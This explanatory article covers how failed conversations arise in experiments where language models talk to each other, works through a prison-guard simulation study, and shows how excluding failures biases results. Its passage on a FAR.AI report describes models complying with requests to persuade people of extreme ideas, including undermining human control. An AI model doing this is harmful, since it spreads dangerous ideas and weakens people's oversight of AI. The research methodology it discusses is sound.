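# Excluding failed conversations from experiments with interacting language models: how it distorts results and how to check

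## How conversations between language models are run and how they fail

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from the continuations it rates as likely. Since about 2023, researchers have had these models talk to each other, usually in pairs, to study persuasion, bargaining or abusive behaviour without recruiting human subjects. Some of these conversations fail. For example, a model playing a customer may start talking like the shop, or two models may thank each other until the software cuts them off. Analysts usually drop failed conversations before computing their results, which can change those results because whatever the experiment varies may also affect which conversations fail.

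### How an experiment runs

An *agent* in these experiments is a language model together with a written instruction, the *system prompt*, that sets out its role, its goals and what it should keep private. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study from Salesforce AI Research, prints its system prompts in full. One agent is a customer who needs a hotel room for a night. Its prompt names the role, lists the requirements (a king bed, Wi-Fi, no more than $150) and gives a private scoring scheme of one point for every dollar under budget and five for each required amenity. The hotel agent's prompt rewards revenue. The two agents exchange only messages, and neither can see the other's prompt.

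To study personality, an experimenter writes it into the same prompt. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on ambiguous shop policies, gives its service agent one of five personas, from "direct" to "very helpful". The software starts the conversation with a prewritten message from the customer. It then sends the persona, the policies and the conversation so far to the service agent's model, which returns a reply. Next, it sends the updated conversation to the customer's model, which returns the next message. These two steps repeat until the service agent closes the case, the customer leaves, or the conversation reaches its turn limit, which is ten by default.

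A *condition* is a setting that the experimenter assigns, such as an agent's personality, its goal or the model behind it. Because the models sample their text, the same pair of prompts gives a different conversation each time. A parameter called *temperature* controls how random the sampling is. One conversation per condition reveals very little, so experimenters run each condition repeatedly. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran every configuration at least ten times.

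After the conversations end, researchers turn each transcript into an outcome, such as whether the persuader succeeded, what price the two agents agreed on, or whether either became abusive. People can do this by reading the transcripts. At scale, researchers mostly use a classifier, now usually another language model with scoring instructions, known as a *judge*. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) scored 48,540 simulated conversations this way in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. In the portion that experts checked, the majority expert rating matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, so the outcomes contain a fair amount of error even when both agents behave as intended.

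### The kinds of failure

A *failed conversation* is one that the analyst judges unusable because an agent broke down. A *valid conversation* is one that passes whatever test the analyst applies. Agents can break down in quite different ways, which are easiest to tell apart in a single setting. The example here is a customer agent booking a room from a hotel agent.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
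| Role switching: an agent speaks as its partner | The customer tells the hotel that its reservation is confirmed |
| Writing both sides of the exchange | The customer asks the price and supplies the hotel's answer in the same message |
| Mirroring the partner | The customer takes up the hotel's sales patter and stops haggling |
| Refusal | The customer announces that it is an AI and cannot book rooms |
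| Looping | Both agents say goodbye, again and again |
| Early ending | The customer signs off before giving any dates |
| Unreadable output | The hotel's message is a run of broken code |
| Software fault | The program delivers the customer's own message back to it as the hotel's reply |

These kinds of failure overlap. Mirroring often comes just before role switching, and many authors count the two together. A model that writes both sides of the conversation is switching roles within a single message. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) screen for this separately, and also for word-for-word repetition of the instructions or of earlier turns.

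Models can get stuck in loops, some mild and some strange. In *MARG* (2024), a system whose agents jointly review scientific papers, the lead agent would thank the others, they would reply "you're welcome", and the pleasantries would continue until the messages were identical. The developers added a check for duplicates. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, recount a finding that Anthropic published in 2025: in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to exchanges of symbols. Such a transcript is useless for studying persuasion, but it is the result of interest in a study of what models do when left alone.

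### Faults of the agents and faults of the setup

The cause of a failure is seldom clear from the transcript. For example, ordinary programming choices can cause role switching, even though it looks like a weakness of the model.

Chat models receive a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled "user" or "assistant", and developers train them to write the assistant's messages. When two models talk to each other, the software has to relabel the history before every turn, so that the model about to respond sees its own messages labelled "assistant" and its partner's labelled "user". If the software keeps the labels fixed, a model can receive a history that leaves unclear which speaker it is.

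*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) tested how the presentation of the conversation history affects whether agents keep their roles. It paired GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations and kept the personas, models and sampling fixed. With the plain history, human annotators found an agent taking its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pairing, but they found none when the software rewrote the history from each agent's own viewpoint. From the first result alone, readers would have attributed the failures to the models. The experiment also showed a problem with automated checking, because the judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with rewritten history, in which people saw nothing wrong.

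Other setup faults are more ordinary. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) limited each message to 50 tokens (word fragments), which cut sentences off in the middle. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent called Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, because the chat platform had tagged them with its user ID. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent whose persona broke down after it lost its system-level prompt. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to fix identity confusion by inserting reminders of each agent's identity into the history, but the reminders leaked into the dialogue and often made the confusion worse.

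An experimenter can fix a setup fault and rerun the whole study. If a failure persists in a sound setup, it is part of how the agents behave under those conditions and is harder to dismiss as noise.

### The echoing study

Shekkizhar and colleagues call it *echoing* when an agent abandons its assigned identity and takes on its partner's. They combined 22 versions of the customer agent with three versions of the seller, for a total of 66 configurations, and collected more than 2,500 conversations. These were about hotel bookings, car sales, industrial supplies and, as a contrast, a medical consultation.

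In some transcripts, an agent takes on the other party's role. One hotel customer tells the clerk "I've saved that offer for you" and asks whether it can help with anything else, and the clerk still books the room. In another transcript, a purchasing agent running on OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort is supposed to buy battery cells, but it responds to a supplier's vague answer by drawing up a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

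To detect echoing, the team gave GPT-4o each complete conversation, a description of both roles and a list of signs to look for, such as a customer who welcomes guests. The model reported whether echoing had occurred and, if so, which agent was at fault and which message was the first out of character. Human reviewers who applied the same criteria without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with them 91.1% of the time. When the team gave a sample of transcripts to several judges, they all found echoing, but the measured rate depended on the judge. GPT-4o flagged 28% of the transcripts, Claude Haiku 40.9% and GPT-4.1 46.2%.

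In the three commercial settings, the echoing rate ranged from about 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across these settings, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o went from 58% in car sales to 17% in industrial supplies. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 32.8%, against 37.7% for those that don't, and raising the reasoning effort from low to high made no difference. Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests was not enough to prevent echoing. The medical consultation produced much less echoing, perhaps because doctor and patient are harder to confuse, though one small Llama model still reached 30%.

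Echoing tended to come late, on average at turn 7.6, in conversations that allowed each agent about twelve turns. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it was around turns three and four. *Under the Surface* (2024) also found that role switching in older models was rare in the first six messages, and that its frequency differed as much as tenfold between the occupations that experimenters assigned. Some of the link with length exists because longer conversations offer more chances to slip out of role, but *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of another possible cause. It identified a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the user's perspective on a dialogue from the assistant's. Activity along that direction faded as simulated conversations went on, which is consistent with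 the idea that a model playing a customer gradually returns to the helpful assistant role it was trained for.

The most effective remedy was a small format change that required each reply to state the agent's role in one field and give the message in another. Echoing fell to 9%, but that figure covers only the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The team could not run the format on the Gemini models, which included the model that echoed most, so comparing 9% with the 32.8% for reasoning models overstates the improvement. All the rates also cover only completed conversations, which made up 93.2% of the total in this study.

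### Role failure in the models of 2026

The models in the Salesforce study are more than a year old. More recent measurements come mostly from *user simulators*, agents that play a customer, patient or student so that developers can test an assistant. These conversations are less adversarial than negotiations between agents with competing goals, and none of the work below repeats the echoing test on current models.

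*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a current rate of role switching. It tested 20 assistants, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, against simulated users with private persona cards. An automated audit passed an average of 95.7% of the conversations across five subject areas. The audit also checks for factual slips and leaks of hidden information, so role switching can account for only part of the remaining 4.3%.

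Human raters in *RoleFUZZER* (2026) checked more directly whether simulated users drifted into the responder's role, and 95.3% of their ratings of single turns were acceptable. If one turn in 21 went wrong independently of the others, 38% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one bad turn. Bad turns probably cluster, which would make the true share of affected conversations lower, though still higher than the share of bad turns.

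Failures can be very rare in tightly specified tasks. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports four incorrect replies out of 312 from its simulated user. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), people inspected 2,345 simulated-user turns and found that all of them fitted the preceding message, but the software had recovery mechanisms, so this result excludes any failures they repaired. Failures seem more common in long tasks. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) counted 137 failures in 500 workflows when the large open model Qwen3 235B simulated the user, and 34 with an improved method. Half of the original failures were goal drift, meaning skipped or misordered steps, and nearly every failed conversation ended too early.

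These figures depend most on how a valid conversation is defined. Gul and colleagues found that the best earlier simulator produced a valid conversation only 14.1% of the time, and their own 46.2%. Their definition requires clean output, a proper ending, at least 80% of the task's content, and messages that at least one of three detectors classifies as human-written. GPT-5.6 Sol, which follows its instructions well, passed the detector test in 10.2% of conversations. A researcher studying negotiation would be unlikely to exclude the rest because the writing was too polished.

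Role failure has become uncommon in well-built simulations, but researchers should still expect it in experiments with long conversations, competing goals or weaker models.

### Keep, rerun, rescore or drop

One way to handle failed conversations is to keep them in the analysis with whatever outcome they received. Deng and colleagues, for example, keep interrupted conversations and apply no validity filter to their main comparisons.

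Another way to handle a failure is to rerun the whole conversation or only the failed message. For example, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), when a simulated user repeats its previous turn, the software regenerates the repeated message at a slightly higher temperature.

The analyst can also rescore the conversation, keeping it in the data and deciding its outcome by a stated rule. For example, a persuader that slips into its target's role might count as having failed to persuade. Or the analyst might cut the transcript where the fault begins and score what came before. *PersonaForge* (2026) describes making such cuts in conversations meant for training data. Its software flags a possible role reversal whenever a simulated user's message exceeds 1,500 characters, because 99.2% of real users' follow-up messages are shorter than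 that.

Dropping failed conversations takes the least work. The analyst writes an *exclusion rule*, a stated test for which conversations to remove, and computes every result from the rest. Researchers who had language models play a prison guard and a prisoner did this.

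## An experiment that dropped its failed conversations

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had college students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. The experiment ended early because the guards had become abusive. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) used a similar setting with pairs of language models to study when a prisoner agent can persuade a guard agent to do something, and what makes either agent abusive.

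Some numbers differ between the paper's October 2024 preprint and its 2025 journal article. The design, counts and estimates given first here are from the preprint.

### The prison and its prompts

The team used five small models that anyone can download: Llama3, Orca2, Command-r, Mixtral and Mistral2. All are now more than two years old. In each conversation, the same model played both parts.

Both agents' prompts included the same short description of the prison and the same communication rules. The agents had to write in the first person and include only what they were telling their partner, without narration or private thoughts. In half the scenarios, the prompts also described the conversation as part of a replication of the Stanford experiment that the researchers could stop. Independently of this, half the scenarios included a warning that the conversation might turn toxic.

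The rest of each prompt was private. The guard's goal was always to keep control of the prison. The prisoner's goal was either to get an extra hour of yard time or to get the guard's help in escaping. The team gave the guard an abusive personality ("Be merciless, tough"), a respectful one, or none ("blank"). Prisoners were rebellious, peaceful or blank. The team ran five of the nine possible pairings: both agents blank, and each of the four combinations of an abusive or respectful guard with a rebellious or peaceful prisoner. A blank guard therefore never met a prisoner with a personality, which causes a problem later.

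Five pairings, two goals and the two optional passages, each included or left out, make 40 scenarios per model. The team ran each scenario ten times, for 400 conversations per model and 2,000 in all. Every conversation had 19 messages. The guard sent ten, including the first and last, and the prisoner sent nine. The agents had to send all 19 even if the prisoner achieved its goal in its second message.

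### How people labelled the conversations

Thirteen researchers read the transcripts and gave each conversation one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yes | The guard grants the prisoner's goal, or holds out some prospect of it |
| No | The prisoner asks and the guard refuses |
| Not tried | The prisoner never raises its goal |
| NA | The conversation has a critical fault, such as role switching or one message with lines for both characters |

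"Yes" was a generous category. A guard who offered to speak to a supervisor about a release counted as persuaded.

The NA label corresponds to what Campedelli and colleagues call a "fatally flawed" conversation. To pass, the agents had to keep to their own turns and roles. Wandering off the subject was not a fatal flaw, so a conversation in which the prisoner spent nine messages asking for a blanket was valid and was labelled "not tried". Because each conversation got only one label, a fatal flaw presumably overrode any success. A conversation could therefore be excluded because the prisoner slipped into the guard's role in the eighth message, even if it had won its yard time in the second. Most successes came in the prisoner's first three messages, which left the agents a dozen or more messages in which to make such a mistake.

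Two people labelled each conversation independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. The labellers saw only the transcript and the prisoner's goal. The team hid the model, the personalities and the optional passages from them so that expectations about, say, abusive guards wouldn't influence the labels. This was a sensible precaution, but a reader can often tell from the transcript that a guard is abusive.

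The first two readers disagreed on the outcome of 18.5% of Command-r conversations, 26.75% of Llama3's and 31.7% of Orca2's, or 308 of 1,200 in total. Orca2 also had the most failed conversations of the three. Some disagreements must have been about whether a guard's vague promise counted as a "yes" or a "no", and others about whether the conversation had failed at all. The preprint has no breakdown by label, so it's unclear how many exclusions depended on the third reader.

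It is also unclear who read the 800 transcripts from Mixtral and Mistral2. Campedelli and colleagues write in the main text that they annotated all 2,000 conversations, but the procedure in the appendix, with two readers and a referee, covers only the 1,200 from Llama3, Orca2 and Command-r. Somebody judged the other 800, since the team reports failure rates for both models, but perhaps not in the same way.

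### From 2,000 conversations to 993

The failures were spread very unevenly across the models. In this table, which follows the one in the preprint, each cell for a single goal covers 200 conversations.

| Model | Failed, yard time | Failed, escape | Failed, both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-r | 4 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| Llama3 | 30 (15%) | 23 (11.5%) | 53 (13.25%) |
| Orca2 | 71 (35.5%) | 77 (38.5%) | 148 (37%) |
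| Mixtral | 150 (75%) | 141 (70.5%) | 291 (72.75%) |
| Mistral2 | 181 (90.5%) | 181 (90.5%) | 362 (90.5%) |

The team first dropped all 800 conversations from Mixtral and Mistral2, of which 653 had failed and 147 were valid. They then dropped the 207 failed conversations from the other three models, which left 993, slightly under half of the total. Command-r produced 394 of these, Llama3 347 and Orca2 252, so the model that failed least has the most weight in any pooled result.

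The toxicity analysis uses all 993 conversations. For the persuasion regression, the team further excluded every conversation in which the prisoner never asked for its goal. The prisoner never asked in 90.9% of Llama3's valid escape conversations, 68.1% of Command-r's and 47.9% of Orca2's. The preprint's percentages imply that only about 143 of the 498 valid escape conversations reached the regression. For the escape goal, this filter removed far more conversations than role switching did.

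Campedelli and colleagues take these prisoners' silence as a sign that the models implicitly recognised how unlikely an escape was. That may be right, but a model that lost track of its goal, or avoided the subject of escape because of its safety training, would have received the same label.

### What the team found

The prisoner's goal had the largest effect on persuasion. Llama3 prisoners obtained yard time in 65.29% of valid conversations and an escape in 3.38%. The figures were 50.5% and 5% for Command-r, and 23% and 6.5% for Orca2. These percentages exclude failed conversations, which matters most for Orca2. The escape figures are based on only about 24 successes across the three models.

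Success tended to come early. When the prisoner obtained yard time, it did so within its first three messages in 87% of cases with Llama3 and 84% with Command-r. The exception was Orca2 when the goal was escape. Most of its eight successes came in the middle third of the conversation.

To separate the influences on success, the team fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each setting multiplies the odds of success. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Among conversations in which the prisoner asked, the odds of success were 9.3 times as high for yard time as for escape, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 16.3. The preprint describes this as a likelihood 9.3 times higher, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of escape requests succeeded, for example, multiplying the odds by 9.3 would give a success rate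 of 51% for yard time, about five times as high.

The agents' personalities also affected the odds of success. Compared with two agents given no personality, a respectful guard raised the odds by a factor of 3.1 when the prisoner was peaceful and 1.9 when it was rebellious. An abusive guard cut the odds by about the same amount whether the prisoner was peaceful (76%) or rebellious (78%).

The team measured antisocial behaviour with software rather than human readers. The ToxiGen-RoBERTa classifier estimated the probability that each message was toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored harassment and violence. The main measure was the share of messages in a conversation that scored above 0.5. The guard was nearly always the more toxic of the two agents, and some toxicity appeared even when neither agent was given a personality. The prisoner's goal made little difference, as toxicity was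 only 1.6 percentage points lower when the prisoner wanted yard time. Telling the agents about the research or warning them about toxicity also had little effect.

The team estimated that an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by 25 percentage points compared with a blank guard, and that a respectful guard lowered it by 12. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10 points and a peaceful one by nearly 3. These estimates are less reliable than they look because a blank guard only ever faced a blank prisoner, so the data cannot separate the effect of giving the guard a personality from that of giving the prisoner one. Adding 10 points to both guard estimates and subtracting 10 from both prisoner estimates would fit the data exactly as well.

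The combinations don't have this problem. The team's estimates add up to toxicity about 36 points above the blank pair for an abusive guard with a rebellious prisoner, and about 28 points above it for an abusive guard with a peaceful prisoner. For a respectful guard, the totals are 2 points below the blank pair with a rebellious prisoner and 10 points below with a peaceful one. The difference between an abusive and a respectful guard, about 38 points, is also well defined and is by far the largest effect on toxicity in the study. The data still support the conclusion that the guard's personality drives toxicity, at least among valid conversations, but not the claim that a peaceful prisoner slightly increases it.

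Campedelli and colleagues also checked whether one agent's toxicity helped predict the other's in the next message. In most conversations it didn't, and they conclude that the assigned personalities matter more than provocation. But each agent sent only nine or ten messages, so a test on a single conversation would miss all but the strongest reactions.

### The published version

The journal version of *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, added OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a sixth model but still excluded Mixtral and Mistral2 from the analysis. Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), the Italian research institute where several of the authors work, reports more of the results in an article and interview also titled *I Want to Break Free!* (2026).

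| | Preprint (2024) | Journal version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 6 |
| Scenarios | 200 | 240 |
| Conversations run | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Conversations from the models kept | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Success with yard time, compared with escape | Odds 9.3 times as high | "35 times more likely" |
| Success with an abusive guard | Odds 76% to 78% lower | 91% lower |
| Toxicity with an abusive guard | Up 25 points | Up 25% |
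| Toxicity with a respectful guard | Down 12 points | Down 12% |

The toxicity results barely changed, but the effect of the goal on persuasion almost quadrupled. The figure of 35 is probably another odds ratio, since the preprint used similar wording for one. FBK doesn't explain the increase. GPT-4.1 changed the data, but the team may also have changed the regression or the conversations included in it, so the new model may not explain the increase. Anyone who cites the size of this effect should say which version it comes from.

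The total of 1,600 conversations must include failed ones from the models that the team kept, because four models with 400 conversations each make exactly 1,600. The failure rates that FBK reports for Mixtral and Mistral2 match the preprint's, which suggests that the team reused the older conversations unchanged. If so, at least 207 of the 1,600 failed, not counting any failures by GPT-4.1. FBK describes GPT-4.1 as one of the robust models, but in the negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, it took on its partner's identity in 5% to 13% of conversations, depending on the setting. A failure rate of zero in the prison conversations would therefore be surprising.

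### Two defences of the exclusions

Campedelli and colleagues say they dropped Mixtral and Mistral2 because the models produced so few valid conversations, 109 for Mixtral and 38 for Mistral2. Across 40 scenarios, that averages fewer than three per scenario for Mixtral and fewer than one for Mistral2, which is far too few to estimate how personality affects either model.

This defence is reasonable within limits. Leaving out a whole model also does less harm than leaving out selected conversations, because the comparisons within each remaining model don't change. But it narrows the conclusion to models that can keep to their roles in this prison, as the team says in both versions.

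The other defence, which Campedelli and colleagues give in the appendix, is that each model failed about equally often whichever goal the prisoner had. They suggest that the small differences are random noise. The largest gap is 4.5 percentage points, for Mixtral, and the largest among the models they kept is 3.5, for Llama3. With 200 conversations per goal, gaps of this size occur by chance quite often, so noise could explain them. But the true rates could still differ. If the conversations are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for Llama3's gap runs from about 3 points in the opposite direction to 10 in the observed direction. Even if the rates were identical, different sorts of conversation could have gone missing under each goal.

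More importantly, this defence covers only the goal. Most of the conclusions about toxicity, and several of those about persuasion, concern personality, but neither the preprint nor FBK's account of the journal version has a table of failures by personality. If Orca2's 148 failures were spread evenly over the five pairings, about 30 of the 80 conversations in each would have failed. The failures could just as well be concentrated among the abusive guards, and the table by goal would look the same.

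Someone with the stored runs and the readers' labels could make such a table in minutes by counting the failures for each pairing. The team's public simulation software stores each experiment's settings along with its conversations.

### Inside two failed conversations

The appendix also reproduces parts of two excluded conversations. In the Mixtral conversation, the guard is polite, and for the first four messages each agent speaks only for itself, though both add bracketed notes about how the scene should develop. The prisoner says it wants to get out. In its third message, the guard replies that it cannot help with an escape, then writes the prisoner's answer and its own next response. Soon afterwards, the prisoner agent switches from dialogue to narrating what the two characters do.

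The conversation from Mistral2 breaks down immediately. The guard's opening message should be a single speech to the prisoner, but the model writes an entire scene with stage directions and lines for both characters. The guard orders the prisoner to scrub its cell, calls it a "little worm" and threatens it. The prisoner agent's first message asks for more yard time, then writes the guard's scornful refusal. In the guard's second message, the prisoner has been released and thanks the guard for its "tough love", and the guard promises to come after it again if it slips up. With 15 messages still to come, the prisoner agent's next message begins with advice on how such an exchange should go, then retells much of the story.

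Campedelli and colleagues compare failures like these to persona drift, a gradual loss of the assigned character. They cite *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, in which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French. At each round, they asked one copy a test question and used a program to score how well its answer followed its instruction. Over eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less and began to follow its partner's.

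Drift plausibly explains the Mixtral conversation. It can't explain the Mistral2 one, because the model wrote both parts in the first message, when there was no earlier conversation. That also rules out confusing labels in the conversation history, another possible cause of role switching. The model may have read its prompt as a request to write a prison scene. If so, a clearer prompt might have prevented many of the 362 failed Mistral2 conversations, and the setup would be at least partly at fault.

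The team's rule clearly excluded the Mistral2 conversation. Because the prisoner agent wrote the guard's answers itself, the conversation can't show how persuasive that agent was. Both agents wrote the insults, so they can't be attributed to the guard agent. Yet the transcript contains a request for yard time, a refusal and a great deal of verbal abuse, all of which the study set out to count. The toxicity software could still have scored the conversation as a whole. The appendix doesn't give the personalities assigned in this run, so it is unclear whether the guard was abusive because its prompt told it to be.

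## Why dropping failed conversations can change the answer

Suppose guards told to be merciless often produce transcripts like the Mistral2 one, which has plenty of insults but a single agent writing both parts. Excluding these transcripts would remove many of the harshest conversations from the abusive condition and few from the respectful one, so abusive guards would look milder than they were. This is *post-treatment selection*, which means choosing which cases to analyse based on something that happened after the experimenter assigned the condition and that the condition may have affected. The term comes from medical trials, where the condition is a treatment. The cases that get the same condition form one *arm* of the experiment.

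### What random assignment does

Conversations under the same condition turn out differently because some topics are touchier than others and because the random sampling of text sends some conversations in a bad direction early on. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly across the conditions, apart from chance. Running every condition on the same list of topics, with many repeats, has much the same effect. If the outcomes then differ by more than chance would allow, the condition must have caused the difference.

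A planned conversation is a slot in the experiment with a topic and a run number but no condition yet. Statisticians give each one two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is the outcome it would have under condition 1, and Y(0) is the outcome under condition 0. The experimenter sees only one of them. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the fundamental benefit of randomisation is that it balances these potential outcomes across the conditions. Without that balance, a harm rate can be wrong by at most 100 percentage points, but the bias can be arbitrarily large for an outcome with no limits, such as an average sale price.

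Validity also has a potential value under each condition. V(1) is 1 if the conversation would pass the exclusion rule under condition 1 and 0 if it would fail, and V(0) is defined the same way for condition 0. An analyst who drops failed conversations keeps those with V(1)=1 in the condition 1 arm and those with V(0)=1 in the condition 0 arm. These two groups can be quite different, even though random assignment makes the full arms alike.

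Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate this with an imaginary civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose a researcher looks only at students who have little interest in politics once the class is over. Among students who took the class, these are the ones it failed to interest, and they come disproportionately from poor families. Among students who didn't take it, they also include many whom the class would have interested. The second group may well vote more, which would make the class appear to reduce turnout even if it doesn't affect turnout at all.

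### The valid-only difference in two parts

A *valid-only analysis* compares conditions using valid conversations alone. Let T be the condition (1 or 0), V the validity of the conversation and Y its outcome. The analysis then estimates this difference:

E[Y | T=1, V=1] − E[Y | T=0, V=1]

E stands for an average, and whatever follows the vertical bar says which conversations the average covers. Because of random assignment, the valid conversations in arm 1 are a fair sample of all the planned conversations that would be valid under condition 1. The same goes for arm 0. The difference therefore equals:

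E[Y(1) | V(1)=1] − E[Y(0) | V(0)=1]

The two averages cover different groups of conversations, so this is not yet the effect of anything. Subtracting E[Y(0) | V(1)=1] and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it into two parts:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V(1)=1] + ( E[Y(0) | V(1)=1] − E[Y(0) | V(0)=1] )

The first part is a real effect. It is the average change that condition 1 makes to the conversations that would be valid under condition 1. This may differ from the average effect of condition 1 on all conversations.

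The second part, in the round brackets, is the selection bias. It is the difference between the average outcome that conversations kept under condition 1 would have had under condition 0 and the average outcome of conversations kept under condition 0. Both averages are of outcomes under condition 0, so the selection bias does not include the effect of the condition on the outcome.

*Estimation of Limited Dependent Variable Models With Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (Angrist, 2001) uses the same step to study how a third child affects a mother's work. The estimate there is biased because families choose whether to have the child, and random assignment would remove that bias. But economists also ask how a treatment changes the hours of those who work, and Angrist points out that "even an ideal randomized experiment" can't answer that, since the treatment may change who works. Measuring toxicity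 only among valid conversations has the same problem, since the treatment may change which conversations are valid.

The bias occurs only if the experimental condition affects which conversations fail and failure is related to the outcome, usually because something else influences both failure and the outcome. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) describes the result, which many statisticians call *collider bias*. The condition and the outcome are associated among the conversations that are kept, even if the condition doesn't change the outcome of any of them.

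### Heated and calm topics

In an invented example, an experimenter compares two system prompts, A and B, on 50 heated topics and 50 calm ones. Under either prompt, 80% of heated conversations and 10% of calm ones turn harmful. The choice of prompt therefore has no effect on harm, but it does affect which conversations break down.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations among all 100 | 45 (45%) | 45 (45%) |
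| Heated conversations that fail | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Calm conversations that fail | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Valid conversations | 40 heated, 40 calm | 30 heated, 50 calm |
| Harmful conversations among the valid | 36 (45%) | 29 (36.25%) |

The last row assumes that, within each kind of topic, the failed conversations were as harmful as the rest. That leaves prompt A with 32 harmful heated conversations and 4 harmful calm ones, and prompt B with 24 and 5. Although each prompt loses 20% of its conversations, B's rate of harmful conversations appears 8.75 percentage points lower than A's.

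In the decomposition, B is condition 1. If the conversations that survive under B had run under A instead, 36.25% of them would have been harmful, compared with 45% of those that survive under A. The real effect is zero, so the whole difference of −8.75 points is bias.

A larger experiment would make the wrong result more convincing. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance with 80 valid conversations in each arm, but with 800 it would be clearly statistically significant, even though the error would be just as large.

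The bias can also hide a real effect. Suppose that prompt B makes every heated conversation harmful. Then 55% of all conversations under B are harmful, ten points more than under A. But only 35 of B's 80 valid conversations are harmful, or 43.75%, so B still looks slightly safer than A. Among these valid conversations, the real effect raises the harm rate by 7.5 points, but the bias lowers it by 8.75 points.

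In this example, the analyst could avoid the problem by comparing heated conversations with heated ones and calm ones with calm ones. This works because the analyst knows the topic of each conversation, and topic is the only thing that links failure to harm. In a real experiment, the link might be an insult in the second message or some other event in the conversation that nobody recorded.

### Which way the bias runs

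If prompt B had lost 20 calm conversations instead of 20 heated ones, 43 of its 80 valid conversations (53.75%) would have been harmful, and B would look 8.75 points more dangerous than A. The direction of the bias depends on which conversations fail, and either kind could plausibly fail more often.

Excluding failed conversations makes a condition look less harmful than it was if the most hostile ones are lost, and more harmful if the most peaceful ones are lost. An abusive persona may push a model until its safety training leads it to say that it is an AI and won't continue. If the analyst excludes these refusals, only the milder conversations in the abusive condition remain. Peaceful conversations can also fail, because two courteous agents with nothing to argue about may start to mirror each other or get stuck exchanging thanks. The failed Mixtral conversation in the prison experiment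 was polite until it failed, and dropping many like it would make respectful guards look more toxic than they were.

In persuasion experiments, the effect of dropping failed conversations depends on when conversations stop. If the software ends a conversation as soon as the target agrees, unsuccessful conversations run longer and have more chances to break down. Dropping the broken ones then removes mostly unsuccessful attempts and inflates the success rate, particularly for a prompt that makes the persuader keep trying. In the prison experiment, conversations continued after the prisoner had won, so exclusion may have removed successes instead. If so, a prompt that leads to quick wins would look less effective than it is.

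Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested models released after August 2025. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone of plainly harmful ideas, and they declined 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermining human control. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all requests, including those about mass murder and torture.

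Suppose two such models are compared on 50 ordinary topics and 50 extreme ones. When they try, both succeed 40% of the time on ordinary topics and 10% on extreme ones. The first model attempts every topic and succeeds in 25% of its conversations. The second refuses every extreme topic. Dropping those refusals gives it a success rate of 40%, which makes it look more persuasive than the first model, whereas counting them as failures to persuade would give it 20% and reverse the ranking.

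Dropping one kind of failed conversation can also distort two results at once. Campedelli and colleagues found that, in all three models they analysed, valid conversations in which the prisoner got its way were generally less toxic. If the failed conversations were mostly hostile, dropping them probably lowered the measured toxicity and raised the measured success rate.

### Evidence from experiments on people

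Researchers who run experiments on people have dealt with this problem for longer. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 articles with experiments, published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. In 46.7% of them, the researchers selected cases by something the treatment could have affected, or adjusted for it in a regression. About a quarter of the articles selected cases this way, as analysts do when they drop failed conversations. These figures don't measure how often the practice changed a conclusion, but in nine of the 75 articles, the researchers' own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable they selected by or adjusted for.

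Montgomery and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how much this can distort results. In April 2017 they gave 1,234 people recruited online a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. Half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants leaned Democratic, and reading this lowered support for keeping Eid in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

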